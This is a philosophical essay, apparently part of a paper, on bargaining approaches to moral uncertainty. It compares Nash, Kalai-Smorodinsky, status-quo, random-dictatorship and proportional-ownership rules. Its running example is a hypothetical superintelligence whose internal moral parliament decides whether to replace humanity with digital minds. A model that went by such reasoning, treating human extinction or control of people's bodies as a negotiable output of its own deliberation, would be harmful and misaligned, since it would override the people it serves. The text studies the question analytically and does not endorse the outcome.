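Greaves and Cotton-Barratt worked out their condition to investigate fanaticism, in which a very unlikely theory determines what a person does because the stakes are enormous according to that theory. They describe Heiyau, a woman who is almost sure that insects can't suffer. But there are about 10¹⁹ insects, so she spends nearly all her time and money on them just in case. The survival condition could look like another example of fanaticism. If the Milky Way is one ten-billionth of the available resources, a credence of one in ten billion in a theory that says humans should keep the whole galaxy would be enough to secure it for them.

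However, Heiyau gives up nearly everything for a theory she hardly believes, whereas W's delegates give up one ten-billionth. In every row of the table, humans' average share is no larger than the credence in H. The parliament grants an unlikely theory's demands if they are small enough. Humans get no special treatment, since a religion that wanted one galaxy filled with temples could get it on the same terms if its demand didn't clash with anyone else's.

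### The Kalai-Smorodinsky alternative

Nash's fourth condition is the most disputed. Luce and Raiffa objected in the 1950s that the best outcome a party could hope for might reasonably affect what it settles for, even if nobody expects it to get that outcome. In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky built this idea into a rival rule, which gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could have made.

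If W and H have equal credence and every galaxy counts equally, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both give humans half of the resources. If every option that gives humans more than half is then removed, the Nash solution doesn't change, because the delegates wouldn't have chosen those options. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, humans' share falls to a third. H's maximum is now half of the resources and W's is still all of them, so this split gives each theory two-thirds of its maximum. It is hard to see why humans should lose a sixth of the resources because of the removal of options that H's delegates would never have won.

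For the survival of a satisfied humanity, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule requires 1 − sq = q, so q = 1/(1 + s). With s = 0.01, the survival chance is about 99.01%, and W and H each get about 99.01% of the most they could have hoped for. Under the Nash solution, survival is certain, and W gives up about one more ten-thousandth of the resources. If humans needed half of everything (s = 0.5), their survival chance would be two-thirds under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, but survival would still be certain under the Nash solution.

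The ordinary version of the rule also doesn't take credence into account. In Treutlein's example, the two players with the same aims together get only half of the surplus, as if they were one person. In a parliament, extra delegates for H would not help humans. One could require each theory's fraction to be proportional to its credence, but with p = 0.2 and s = 0.01 this would reduce the survival chance to about 25%, and splitting H into two equal copies would halve that chance. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention the rule only as an alternative that they don't explore.

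### What people call a compromise

A rule can be judged by whether people would recognise its results as fair compromises, as well as by mathematical conditions. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) investigated this by asking American adults to imagine that their local health department wanted feedback on three proposals. Each proposal would help three equally large groups by different amounts, for example by cutting waiting times or the cost of a visit, and participants picked the "best compromise".

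In one scenario, a proposal would save one group $1 per visit and the other two $101 each, while another would save every group $51. The first has the larger sum, 203 against 153. The second has the larger product, 132,651 against 10,201. Such conflicts are rare: with benefits limited to 1, 51 or 101, the two rules disagreed in only 162 of 19,657 possible scenarios. The main test used 18 of these, each with four kinds of benefit. Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw bar charts in which the largest area marked the largest sum, or three-dimensional boxes in which the largest volume marked the largest product. Each condition produced 216 answers:

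| Participants saw | Largest product | Largest sum | Third proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area chart | 165 (76%) | 26 (12%) | 25 (12%) |
| Volume chart | 145 (67%) | 38 (18%) | 33 (15%) |
| Both charts | 158 (73%) | 24 (11%) | 34 (16%) |
| Numbers only | 116 (54%) | 37 (17%) | 63 (29%) |

Participants favoured the product over the sum in every condition, and by the widest margin with the chart designed to display the sum. The answers without charts are less reliable, because when the two rules agreed, only 56 of 132 matched the proposal both favoured, compared with 85 to 100 in the other conditions. Moore and colleagues also gave similar questions to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. When the rules disagreed, it chose the product even more consistently than people did, but when the rules agreed, it did better than guessing in only one of the four conditions.

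The results support the product as a description of what people mean by compromise, at least in the United States. They don't test the exponents, because the groups were always the same size. It is also doubtful how far they carry over from groups to theories. A patient who saves only $1 can complain of unfairness, but nobody is worse off merely because utilitarianism got a low score. To check whether a simple dislike of inequality explained the answers, Moore and colleagues compared the product with a sum that penalised unequal results. Wherever the two differed, participants preferred the product, however large the penalty.

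### A verdict that softened

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt judged bargaining unfavourably in 2019 for two main reasons. The verdict depends on which decisions the delegates bargain over together, and the rule treats a gamble between extremes as no worse than a real compromise. They thought the best reply would be that the Nash solution is somewhat less prone to fanaticism than maximising expected choiceworthiness. Plant tentatively preferred bargaining in 2022, and by 2024 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regarded the choice between the two approaches as open.

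The rival approach puts all theories on a common scale by giving each the same spread of scores across the options. In the one-issue case, its result can be very close to the Nash solution or very far from it, depending on which options are included. If survival and extinction are the only options, each theory's scores run from 0 to 1, and the agent spares humans only if the credence in H is at least 50%. If the options also include leaving all the resources unused, sparing humans lowers W's score by just 1% of its range, and the required credence falls to about 0.99%. The Nash solution requires 1%, but only because its disagreement point is also that all the resources go unused.

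## Choosing a fixed disagreement point: extinction or the status quo

At 1% credence in H, humans were certain to survive only because W's delegates would have got nothing if the talks failed. Changing only the disagreement point can make extinction certain, while a different choice can make survival certain even if the credence in H is one in a billion.

### Why somebody has to choose

The delegates in a moral parliament are imaginary, so no fact settles what would happen if their talks failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that the task is simply to select a disagreement point that makes the bargaining approach give satisfactory answers. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe the disagreement point as a free variable in that approach. Treutlein has the same difficulty with agents who cooperate without contact, since they don't actually bargain either.

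Moore and colleagues see much less of a problem, because they doubt that people often know what every proposal is worth without knowing what happens if all of them fail. That is a fair point about their health department, where patients would keep their present waiting times. It is less convincing for a superintelligence deciding what to do with everything within its reach, because leaving things alone is one of the policies the delegates disagree about.

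A programmer could settle what happens if the parliament reaches no agreement, for instance by making the agent shut down. But the programmer would then be choosing the disagreement point, and could choose a different one. Newberry and Ord use the same freedom when they have delegates believe that a vote will be decided by lottery, although it won't be. The designer of an imaginary parliament can also decide what delegates expect to happen if bargaining fails. Ideal bargainers agree whenever they all have something to gain, so bargaining may never fail, but the expected result of failure still affects what they agree on.

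The simplest approach is to fix one outcome as the disagreement point, regardless of how the theories rank it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest doing nothing, or doing whatever is best apart from morality. For Kira, the latter would be the pork pie. For a superintelligence, it might be whatever its owner wants, and the delegates would then have to bargain from the owner's interests. The advantage of a fixed point is that nobody can move it by adding a terrible option to the agenda. When the issue is human survival, the obvious candidates are extinction and the status quo.

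### Two kinds of extinction

"Humans die out if the talks fail" could describe two different futures. One is replacement, in which W gets all the resources and fills the universe with happy minds. The other is an empty universe, in which all sentient life on Earth dies, including the animals, and the agent leaves all the resources unused.

In the one-issue case, H scores q, the survival chance, and W scores 1 − 0.01q. The credence in H is again 0.2. If the disagreement point is replacement, W's delegates already have a score of 1. Even a 1% survival chance would lower it by 0.0001, so they refuse, and q = 0. Raising the credence in H to 99% or reducing humans' needs to one ten-billionth of the resources wouldn't help, because W's delegates would still have nothing to gain from any deal that spares us.

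Making replacement the disagreement point gives the largest party its favourite outcome before bargaining begins. With only one issue to decide, the parliament then always follows the most likely theory, which is the rule a parliament was supposed to improve on. Replacement may still seem the natural fallback for an agent with 80% credence in W, because the agent could follow its most likely theory if the delegates failed to agree.

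In the previous section, breakdown meant an empty universe. Survival is then certain if p ≥ s, and otherwise its chance is p/s. Neither W nor H favours an empty universe, so it is hard to see why the agent would ever bring it about. Like the threat of a strike that would ruin both sides, the prospect of it gives both a reason to settle.

There are also possibilities in between. Suppose that humans die out after a breakdown and W gets a fraction d of the resources. W's gain from a deal is then 1 − d − sq, and H's gain is q. The Nash product is highest where

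p/q = (1 − p)s/(1 − d − sq)

which gives q = p(1 − d)/s, or certain survival if that number is above 1. With p = 0.2 and s = 0.01:

| W's share after a breakdown | Credence in H needed for certain survival | Survival chance at 20% credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 100% |
| 50% | 2% | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 100% |
| 98% | 50% | 40% |
| 99.5% | no credence is enough | 10% |
| 100% | no credence is enough | 0% |

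Humans remain safe until W's delegates have almost nothing to gain from an agreement. If they would get 98% without one, an agreement can add at most 2%, and sparing humans for certain would use up half of that.

### Starting from the status quo

If the disagreement point is instead a world in which humans are alive and well and the rest of the cosmos is unused, H scores 1 and W scores practically 0, because the happiness on one planet is negligible next to what a full cosmos could contain. H's delegates already have all they want, so they reject any deal in which humanity's chance of survival is below 1. Humans therefore survive for certain at any credence in H above zero.

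However, the formula can't rank the deals here, because H's gain is zero in every deal that its delegates would accept, which makes every product zero. A deal that gives W 99% of the resources ties with one that gives it nothing. Treutlein breaks the tie with a version of the Nash solution that leaves out of the product any party that can't gain, but still requires that nobody end up worse off than at the disagreement point. Only W's gain remains in the product, so W gets everything that humans don't need.

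Kaczmarek and colleagues treat a similar case differently. George can spend his savings on his dream car or on malaria nets. Commonsense morality permits both, but Peter Singer's utilitarianism, in which George has some credence, requires the nets. The commonsense delegate neither gains nor loses if the money goes to nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues would let George do either, because they don't want a small credence in a demanding theory to take away his freedom to choose. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence could leave 99% of the cosmos empty, even if it had 80% credence that this would be a colossal waste and 20% credence in a theory on which it makes no difference. That seems wrong. Treutlein's tie-break is the better rule here because nobody needs the freedom to waste galaxies, whereas George would have to give up a car he wants.

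### How one theory can block everything

W's delegates get their way under replacement, and H's get theirs under the status quo, both regardless of credence. The reason is the same, and it applies to any theory that ranks the disagreement point first:

1. The delegates can agree on an outcome only if every theory with some credence scores at least as high there as at the disagreement point.
2. Suppose that one theory ranks the disagreement point above every other available outcome. Every other outcome then has a lower score under that theory.
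3. Its delegates therefore reject every other outcome, and the disagreement point is the only one left.

This argument doesn't depend on credence. In the Nash solution, credence affects only the choice among outcomes that all delegates would accept, so a theory can block every change even at a credence of one in a trillion. It loses this power only at a credence of exactly zero. If the theory ranks several outcomes as equally best, the delegates can still choose among those.

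Kaczmarek and colleagues argue that requiring unanimous agreement protects against fanaticism. In their example, a donor has almost no faith in a religion that promises to save souls from hell, but the stakes would be astronomical if it were true. The religion's delegate can't take over the donor's budget, because the other delegates would refuse. However, the same requirement lets the religion's delegate block what everyone else wants. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that an unlikely theory might do so well at the disagreement point that its delegates can rule out anything close to the likelier theory's favourite option. They add, about a related case, that the likelier theory's weak bargaining position can explain such a verdict but doesn't make it less troubling.

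N shows how much damage a veto can do. Suppose that the credences are 79.9% in W, 20% in H and 0.1% in N:

| Disagreement point | Result without N | Result with N at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | humans die out, W gets everything | the same |
| Empty universe | humans survive, W gets 99% | no sentient life anywhere |
| Status quo | humans survive, W gets 99% | humans survive, no additional minds |

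If the disagreement point is extinction, N's delegates reject every alternative because an empty universe is their favourite outcome. All life then ends because the agent has a credence of one in a thousand in N. If the disagreement point is the status quo, N's delegates would still like humans to be gone, but H's delegates prevent that. N's delegates block any increase in the number of minds, so W's delegates can't fill a single galaxy, though the agent has about 80% credence in their theory.

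A few deals might still be possible under the status quo. Relieving the pain of people who already exist is good according to W and adds no minds, so N's delegates could agree to it. Jane's decision to buy malaria nets is a compromise of this kind. Kaczmarek and colleagues give total utilitarianism a score of 10 if all her money goes to fertility treatment, −10 if it goes to contraception and 3 if it goes to nets. For anti-natalism, they swap the 10 and the −10 but keep the 3 for nets.

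We can adapt the case by fixing "doing nothing", which scores 0 on both theories, as the disagreement point and using Jane's credences as exponents. If she gives a fraction f to fertility treatment and the rest to nets, the split scores 3 − 13f on anti-natalism, which is negative if f is above 3/13, or about 23%.

| Credence in total utilitarianism | Fertility treatment | Nets |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 100% |
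| 90% | 16% | 84% |
| 99% | 22% | 78% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

However confident Jane becomes, she can't give more than 23% to fertility treatment until she rules out anti-natalism completely. Then she gives everything.

An open-minded agent would have some credence in many theories. With enough theories in the parliament, almost every change would have an opponent, which could block it if the status quo were the disagreement point. For example, cosmic preservationists, who want lifeless planets left alone, could block the use of other galaxies. The parliament of Poland-Lithuania had this problem from 1652, when a single deputy's objection first ended a session. Such an objection also cancelled everything the session had passed.

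The majority might prefer to go ahead without the objectors. Treutlein describes three agents who would score 5, 5 and 15 if each pursued its own aims. The two with 5 could cooperate and get 8 each, which would reduce the third agent's score to 5. No available agreement gives those two 8 each and the third 15, so they do better by rejecting any deal that guarantees the third agent 15. Treutlein considers this a strong argument against using the outcome of each agent pursuing its own aims as the disagreement point. The delegates for W and H would have a similar reason to leave out N's delegates, but they could act alone only if the rules let a large enough majority proceed.

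Excluding every theory below 1% credence would again make the verdict depend on how one counts theories. A theory with 1.2% would lose its veto if somebody split it into two versions with 0.6% each.

### Which status quo?

Theories rank whole futures, so using "the world as it is now" as a disagreement point requires saying how the world would continue. The version used so far assumes that the world stays as it is, with humans safe on Earth forever and the rest of the cosmos unused. This makes the arithmetic easy, but nobody expects it to happen.

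A more realistic version sets the disagreement point at what would happen if the agent did nothing. That is clear enough for Jane, who can leave her money in the bank. But a superintelligence might already be running hospitals and power grids. Switching itself off could then kill many people, and keeping the grids running would be doing something. Other people would also keep acting, and might settle other galaxies or build a second superintelligence.

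What humans would do without a deal matters greatly for the version of H under which every galaxy counts equally. The Nash solution gives humans what they would have had without a deal, plus a fraction p of whatever neither side would have had. In the frozen world, humans have almost nothing beyond Earth, so a 20% credence gives them about 20% of the resources. Suppose instead that humans left to themselves would settle 60% of the cosmos, in ways that are worthless according to W, and leave the rest unused. The deal then gives them 60% plus a fifth of the remaining 40%, or 68% in total.

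Humanity might also die out without the agent's help, through a war or a pandemic for example. Let r be the chance that humans would survive if the agent did nothing. The satisfied version of H then scores r at the disagreement point, and its delegates can't insist on a higher survival chance than that. If W still gets nothing without a deal, the survival chance under the Nash solution is p/s + (1 − p)r, up to a maximum of 1. With s = 0.01:

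| Survival chance without a deal | 0.1% credence in H | 0.5% credence in H | 1% credence in H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| 50% | 60% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The top row is the empty universe, and the bottom row is the frozen world. Survival is certain at every credence only in the bottom row, so this certainty depends on assuming the present world is perfectly safe. The assumption makes no difference once the credence in H reaches 1%.

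Even a disagreement point with no risk of extinction wouldn't guarantee humanity's survival if people in that world were often ill or poor. Suppose that under H, extinction scores 0, life as it is now scores 0.6 and full flourishing scores 1. H's delegates would then accept a gamble with a 60% chance of flourishing and a 40% chance of extinction, because its expected score is 0.6, the same as the present. Their veto therefore protects human lives only as far as H's score depends on them.

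### Existing claims and status quo bias

The best argument for the status quo is that bargaining normally starts from what people already have. Someone who wants to buy a house can't claim that not seizing it is a concession. As Treutlein notes, the difference between extortion and a fair trade depends on which default is used. Suppose W's delegates offer to spare humans in return for 99% of the cosmos. They are giving something up if the default is replacement, but if the default is the status quo, they are demanding a reward for leaving people alone.

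The marketplace that Kaczmarek and colleagues propose partly supports this argument. It divides the decision maker's own resources among moral theories, so Jane's delegates bargain over her savings and not her neighbour's. A superintelligence may be able to take people's homes and the matter in their bodies, but that doesn't make them its own to distribute.

W's delegates can reply that this assumes the conclusion. A parliament is supposed to give each theory power in proportion to its credence, yet H gets everything it wants even at a credence of one in a billion. W and H also disagree about whether people who already exist have special claims. According to W, their wellbeing matters no more than that of the minds that could replace them, so a disagreement point that protects existing people favors H before the talks begin. And if someone chose that point because it leads to human survival,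 the parliament's verdict gives no further reason to think that humans should survive.

Choosing the status quo would be less circular if it also gave good results in unrelated cases, but its results there are mixed. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a runaway trolley that will kill two strangers unless you push a man with a heavy backpack in front of it. If doing nothing is the disagreement point, the slightest credence in a theory that forbids pushing him is enough to save him. Many people would welcome this, but a utilitarian who sees no moral difference between killing and letting die would object that the procedure presupposes one.

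Using the status quo as the disagreement point can have worse results. In 1800, when slavery was the status quo in much of the world, a slaveholder with even a tiny credence in a theory that ranked the existing order first could not have freed anyone under this rule, however sure he was that slavery was wrong. Similarly, if Kira always ordered the pork pie, the delegates who care only about human welfare could stop her from ever switching to the curry.

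Suppose the positions were reversed, and a superintelligence came to power in a universe that had long been full of happy digital minds. A few thousand humans are in frozen storage, and reviving them and letting them flourish would take 1% of the resources. The status quo is now W's favourite outcome, so the humans stay frozen even if the agent has 99% credence in a theory that would revive them. Anyone who finds this unacceptable doesn't really think the status quo should decide. One could accept it because the digital minds have claims too, but that reason rests on respecting the claims of whoever exists, which doesn't support everything about the status quo.

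In our world, it supports protecting people and their homes, and perhaps animals too. As far as we know, nobody lives in the other galaxies, so nobody there has a claim that the agent would violate by using them. A narrower disagreement point could guarantee existing people their lives and the resources they need, and leave the rest of the cosmos to another rule, perhaps one derived from the theories' preferences. If the other galaxies would be used under that rule, neither N's delegates nor the cosmic preservationists could insist on keeping them unused.

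This is the most defensible of the fixed points, but the charge that W's delegates make against it is correct. Humans would survive because whoever set up the parliament had given them a right to survive, and that right would need a justification from outside the bargaining.

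## Deriving the disagreement point from the theories themselves

A parliament would look less rigged if its disagreement point were calculated from the credences and the theories' own scores instead of picked by hand. The point can be defined by holding a lottery over which theory gets its way, by giving every theory its worst available score, or by dividing the resources among the theories and letting each spend its share. None of these definitions refers to humans, but in the one-issue case, where the credence in H is 20% and humans need 1% of the resources, each can make human survival either certain or only 20% likely, depending on a detail.

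### Random dictatorship

Under random dictatorship, each theory's chance of deciding everything equals its credence. Proportional chances voting, the lottery vote that Newberry and Ord favour, leads to the same result if nobody makes a deal, because delegates then vote for what they like best.

Using a lottery as the disagreement point weakens vetoes. If the disagreement point were an empty universe, N's delegates could insist on the end of all sentient life even if N had a credence of only 0.1%. With a lottery, they can hold out only for something as good, according to N, as a 0.1% chance of an empty universe. If N's score rises in proportion to the empty share, keeping a thousandth of the cosmos empty would be enough. H's delegates start with a 20% chance of human survival and never have to accept less.

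Voting theory offers another argument for random dictatorship. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) restates the known result that it is the only lottery rule that is both efficient and strategyproof when every voter has a strict ranking. Efficient means that no other lottery would be better for someone and worse for nobody, and strategyproof means that no voter can gain by misreporting a preference. But an agent that consults its own parliament already knows how each theory ranks the options, so misreporting is hardly a danger. The result also covers only the lottery, not the deals that delegates make to avoid it.

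In the one-issue case, W's delegates win the lottery with a probability of 80%, and then humans die out and W scores 1. Otherwise H's delegates win, and humans survive. What happens to the other 99% of the resources? H is satisfied with the needed share, so its delegates could do anything with the rest. Their choice turns out to decide the matter:

| What H's delegates would do with the other 99% | W's score at the disagreement point | H's score | Survival chance after bargaining |
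|---|---|---|---|
| Leave all of it to W | 0.998 | 0.2 | 20% |
| Leave W nine-tenths of it | 0.978 | 0.2 | 60% |
| Leave W half of it | 0.899 | 0.2 | 100% |
| Leave the cosmos untouched | 0.8 | 0.2 | 100% |

In the top row, W's score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.998. W gets the same score from a deal with a 20% survival chance, since 1 − 0.01 × 0.2 is also 0.998. W's delegates would reject any higher chance and H's delegates any lower one, so 20% is the only chance both would accept. In the bottom row, W's delegates expect only 0.8 without a deal. Certain survival gives them 0.99, so they accept it. In this version, humans are sure to survive if the credence in H is at least about 9.6%.

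Greaves and Cotton-Barratt warn in a footnote that the random dictatorship point is well defined only if, whenever a theory is indifferent among several best options, all the other theories are indifferent among them too. They set the issue aside, which is reasonable for most of their examples. It matters here because H is indifferent among all the futures in which humans live and flourish, while W ranks those futures from nearly perfect to worthless.

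One repair is to require the party that decides to help the other whenever it can do so without making itself worse off. Soileau (2008), in *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat*, studies this rule for two parties who each have a 50% chance of deciding if they fail to agree. Random serial dictatorship extends the idea to any number of voters, who are drawn in a random order and each in turn narrow the remaining options to their favourites. If H's delegates come first, they keep only the futures in which humans flourish, and W's delegates then choose the one that gives W 99%.

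No repair keeps all the properties that made the lottery attractive. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* proves that no extension to voters with ties in their rankings is both efficient and strategyproof, even on a much weaker definition of strategyproofness. According to *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024), random serial dictatorship satisfies a weak definition, but its lottery may be inefficient even though each outcome it can select is efficient. With several theories in the parliament, delegates might therefore still find a deal that improves on the lottery.

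When W and H are the only theories, assuming that the winner would be considerate gives the result in the top row of the table. Humans then face an 80% chance of extinction because their own advocates would have been considerate if they had won. Humans would be safe if those advocates had been willing to let a universe go to waste for no reason. A rule that penalizes generosity in this way is hard to accept, but so is a rule that avoids the problem by assuming pointless waste.

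### The worst-case point

The worst-case point, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call "anti-utopia", combines the lowest score that each theory gives to any available option. There may be no single option that gets all these scores. For example, suppose Jane is torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism. Giving all her savings to contraception scores −10 on the first theory and giving them all to fertility treatment scores −10 on the second, but no gift scores −10 on both.

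This disagreement point gives no theory a veto, because a theory can block every deal only if it ranks the disagreement point first, and here every theory gets its own lowest score. In the one-issue case, W's lowest score is 0, because the agent could leave all the resources unused, and H's is also 0. The gains are then the same as when the disagreement point is an empty universe, so survival is certain if credence in H is at least 1%.

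But an option nobody would choose can move the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Abdullah, who runs a grant programme and has four applications to consider. He splits his credence between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. One applicant wants to look for a migraine treatment by injecting rats with an enormous number of randomly selected chemicals. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the scores in the table but not Abdullah's credences, so the products of gains are based on equal credences in the two theories.

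| Application | All creatures count | Only humans count | Product without the rat study | Product with the rat study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 | 0 | 600 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Local eradication of a disease | 15 | 9 | 45 | 585 |
| Injecting rats | −50 | 0 | – | 0 |

Without the rat study, the worst scores are 10 and 0, and Abdullah should fund eradicating the disease. Adding the rat study lowers the worst score under the theory that counts all creatures to −50. That theory's delegate now gains a great deal from any of the other three grants and has less reason to hold out for a better one, so the money goes to cash transfers instead. The rat study changes the outcome even though it was never a serious candidate. It is a dominated option, meaning that some other option is better on one theory and at least as good on the rest.

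Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think that dominated options should make no difference, and this is surely right for Abdullah. If they did make a difference, they could badly distort the bargain for an agent that can do almost anything. Suppose it could keep all humans alive in torment, which H scores at −25, so that torment is 25 times as far below extinction as flourishing is above it. Humans are so few by cosmic standards that W's worst score is still about 0. H's delegates now measure their gains from −25, so extinction already counts as a large gain for them. The Nash solution is then extinction for certain, even though nobody has proposed the torment and no theory favours it.

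Their remedy is to take the worst scores only from the Pareto frontier, the options that aren't dominated. That removes the torment, but also the unused universe. In the one-issue case, the frontier runs from extinction, where W scores 1 and H scores 0, to survival, where W scores 0.99 and H scores 1. W's lowest score is now 0.99. W's gain is 0.01(1 − q), H's gain is q, and the product is largest when q = 0.2.

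Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove in general that if two theories disagree about which of two options is better, and the disagreement point is the worst-case point, the Nash solution gives each option a chance equal to the credence in the theory that prefers it. The size of the sacrifice doesn't affect these chances, so humans would have a 20% chance whether they needed 1% of the resources or one ten-billionth.

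So a principle that looks harmless in a grant programme leads to an 80% chance of human extinction. One can resist it on the grounds that a dominated option is sometimes informative. Abdullah learns nothing useful about the other three grants from the rat study, but the agent learns from the unused universe that W's loss from sparing humans is tiny compared with what W could lose. Once survival and extinction are the only options left, they are W's best and worst, and nothing shows that the difference between them is small. The rival method of putting all theories on the same range of scores has the same defect if one takes the range from the frontier, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest.

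The 20% figure is also fragile. If a tenth of a percentage point of credence moves from W to the cosmic preservationists, their favourite future, an untouched cosmos, joins the frontier, and W's lowest score on the frontier falls back to 0. If the preservationists' score equals the untouched share, the Nash solution then leaves about 0.12% of the cosmos untouched and guarantees human survival. A credence of one in a billion would have the same effect on humans. It is odd for human survival to depend on whether the agent gives the rights of dead planets a tiny credence or none.

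### Proportional ownership

In the marketplace Kaczmarek and colleagues propose, the disagreement point is the outcome when each representative spends its own share of the resources as it likes.

For Jane, let f, c and m be the fractions of her savings that go to fertility treatment, contraception and malaria nets. Her gifts then score

- 10f − 10c + 3m on total utilitarianism
- −10f + 10c + 3m on anti-natalism.

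Each side would rather fund its own favourite than nets, whatever the other does. So with equal credences and no contract, their gifts cancel out and both theories score 0. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this an Each-We Dilemma, in which each side does what is best by its own standard but together they do worse. Since the disagreement scores are 0, the Nash product is the two scores multiplied together, or 9m² − 100(f − c)², which is largest when all the money goes to nets.

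A fixed disagreement point of doing nothing gives the same answer at equal credences, but the two approaches diverge as Jane becomes more confident. The last column uses the plain Nash product, as Kaczmarek and colleagues do:

| Credence in total utilitarianism | Fertility share if the fallback is doing nothing | Fertility share under ownership |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 16% | 78% |
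| 99% | 22% | 98% |

The rest of the money goes to nets in every case. At 90%, the anti-natalist representative owns only a tenth of the savings and can undo only a ninth of the other side's gifts, so it has no veto to bargain with. Even when holdings are very unequal, such as £1,000 against £1, a small deal is still possible in which each side moves £1 to the compromise cause, though Plant suggests that holdings this unequal may rule out any deal.

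Lloyd, who developed a separate version called the property rights approach, offers the fullest argument for starting here. Moral uncertainty is partly a problem of scarcity. A surgeon with doubts about utilitarianism might wonder whether to kill one patient for organs that would save five, but the question wouldn't arise if the hospital had unlimited organs. Societies often deal with scarcity by giving people property and letting them trade, and well-informed traders agree only to exchanges that benefit both. Lloyd argues that if the initial shares are fair, the result should be both fair and efficient. The disagreement point then follows from the comparison with a market, so there is no need to try several and keep the one with the nicest results.

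However, the comparison doesn't show that shares equal to credence are the fair ones. Lloyd, like Kaczmarek and colleagues, finds it intuitive that someone with 60% credence in one charity's cause should give it 60% of the money, and they build their theory around that intuition. Anyone who doesn't share it has less reason to accept their theory. A moral theory also has no needs, whereas people have claims to property because they need things or have made them.

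Lloyd's version replaces the Nash solution with a rule called Position Maximin. Unlike the Nash solution, this rule has the technical advantage of needing only each representative's ranking of the deals. It can therefore include a theory that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt had to leave out, one that judges every gamble by its worst result. The rule considers only the efficient deals that every representative would accept. Each representative's satisfaction with a deal is the fraction of those deals that it likes no better than that one, and the rule makes the least satisfied representative as satisfied as possible. For Jane at 90% credence, the acceptable deals give between 71% and 85% to fertility treatment, and the rule picks the midpoint, 78%, as the Nash solution does.

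In the one-issue case, H's representative owns 20% of the resources, uses 1% to keep humans alive and flourishing, and has 19% left over. Human survival is therefore certain before the talks begin, without anyone's permission or a trade. W scores 0.99 if H's representative gives it the spare 19% and 0.8 if not, but humans do equally well either way. Neither the possibility of torment nor a small party of preservationists changes the result.

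Humans are safe whenever p ≥ s, because H's representative then owns enough to support them. The threshold is the same when the disagreement point is an empty universe, but the reason here is simpler. At a credence of 0.5%, which is below the threshold, H's representative owns only half of what humans need. It could offer its share to W's representative in exchange for a chance that humans survive, and the plain Nash product would set that chance at 25%. The chance would be 50% if the disagreement point were an empty universe.

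Even above the threshold, a representative could attack a human preserve. Lloyd's model lets representatives use their property in any way open to the decision maker, and Jane's anti-natalist representative uses half of Jane's savings to cancel the effect of the other half. W's representative has no reason to attack a preserve, but N's does, and 0.1% of a superintelligence's resources might be enough to destroy one. Existing property systems forbid people to use what they own to wreck what others own. The parliament would need such a rule in force before any trading started.

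### Buying survival or drawing lots for it

Representatives can be given shares of property only if there is something to divide. For choices that can't be split, such as whether to push a man in front of a trolley, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each representative a lottery ticket instead. The winner makes the choice, and each representative's chance of winning equals the credence in its theory. Before the draw, the representatives may agree on what the winner will do.

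Sometimes the tickets lead to a firm agreement. In one of their cases, a flood threatens ten giraffes in one mine shaft and twenty canaries in another, and someone has time to block only one shaft. They give equal credence to a theory on which all the animals matter equally and one on which a canary matters a quarter as much as a giraffe. Letting the winner choose a shaft has expected scores of 15 and 7.5 on the two theories, respectively. Blocking neither shaft saves some animals in both and scores 16 and 8, so the representatives agree to that.

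Human survival, taken alone, has no such middle option. If the agent treats it as a single yes-or-no choice, the tickets give the same result as random dictatorship, and humans have a 20% chance of surviving. Kaczmarek and colleagues also describe a variant that replaces the lottery with its most likely result, which here would be extinction.

There is a case for treating survival as a matter of dividing resources and a case for treating it as a yes-or-no choice. Kaczmarek and colleagues insist that nobody can half-respect a man's right not to be pushed, and killing everyone on Earth looks like the same kind of act on a larger scale. But they also count options by how many outcomes differ in value. The bricks in the mine are divisible, but only four outcomes differ in value, so they treat the flood as a choice among separate options. By that test, dividing the cosmos is a matter of resources,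 because W's score changes with every galaxy, but the question of what to do with the people on Earth has only two answers. Their model therefore gives 100% or 20%, depending on which question the agent asks.

Lloyd's treatment of indivisible goods reduces the contrast. If the resources come in several equal parcels, each parcel gets its own lottery. If the cosmos is a single parcel, H has a 20% chance of winning what humans need. With ten parcels, H has an 89% chance of winning at least one, and with a hundred, its chance of winning none is about one in five billion. This helps only if any parcel would meet humans' needs. If they need the one that contains Earth, H's chance of winning it is still 20%, and if H loses, its representative must trade with W's representative to get it.

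### Who owns the Earth?

A superintelligence that divided everything within its reach, and not just its own property, would divide the planet and the people on it. Taken literally, this means W's representative would own 80% of the Earth and presumably 80% of the human bodies.

H's representative could trade to get them back. It has 19% of the cosmos that it doesn't need, and W would probably lose less than 1% by sparing humans, even counting the delay to its expansion, so W's representative would accept. Humans would survive, but only because H's representative had something to offer for their bodies, which is a disturbing way to protect anyone. The trade would also fail if the agent controlled only Earth and humans needed half of it. A fifth of the planet would not be enough, unless H's representative could offer galaxies that the agent hadn't reached yet.

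The alternative is that people already own their bodies and homes, and the agent may divide only what is left. This is closer in spirit to a model built on Jane's own money. Survival would then never be up for negotiation, whatever the credence in H. But this answer takes a side against W, on which ownership is at most a useful convention and a person has no claim to any matter that would produce more happiness elsewhere. Dividing property in proportion to credence was supposed to keep the designer from favouring any theory, but somebody must first decide what the agent owns, and W and H disagree about that too.

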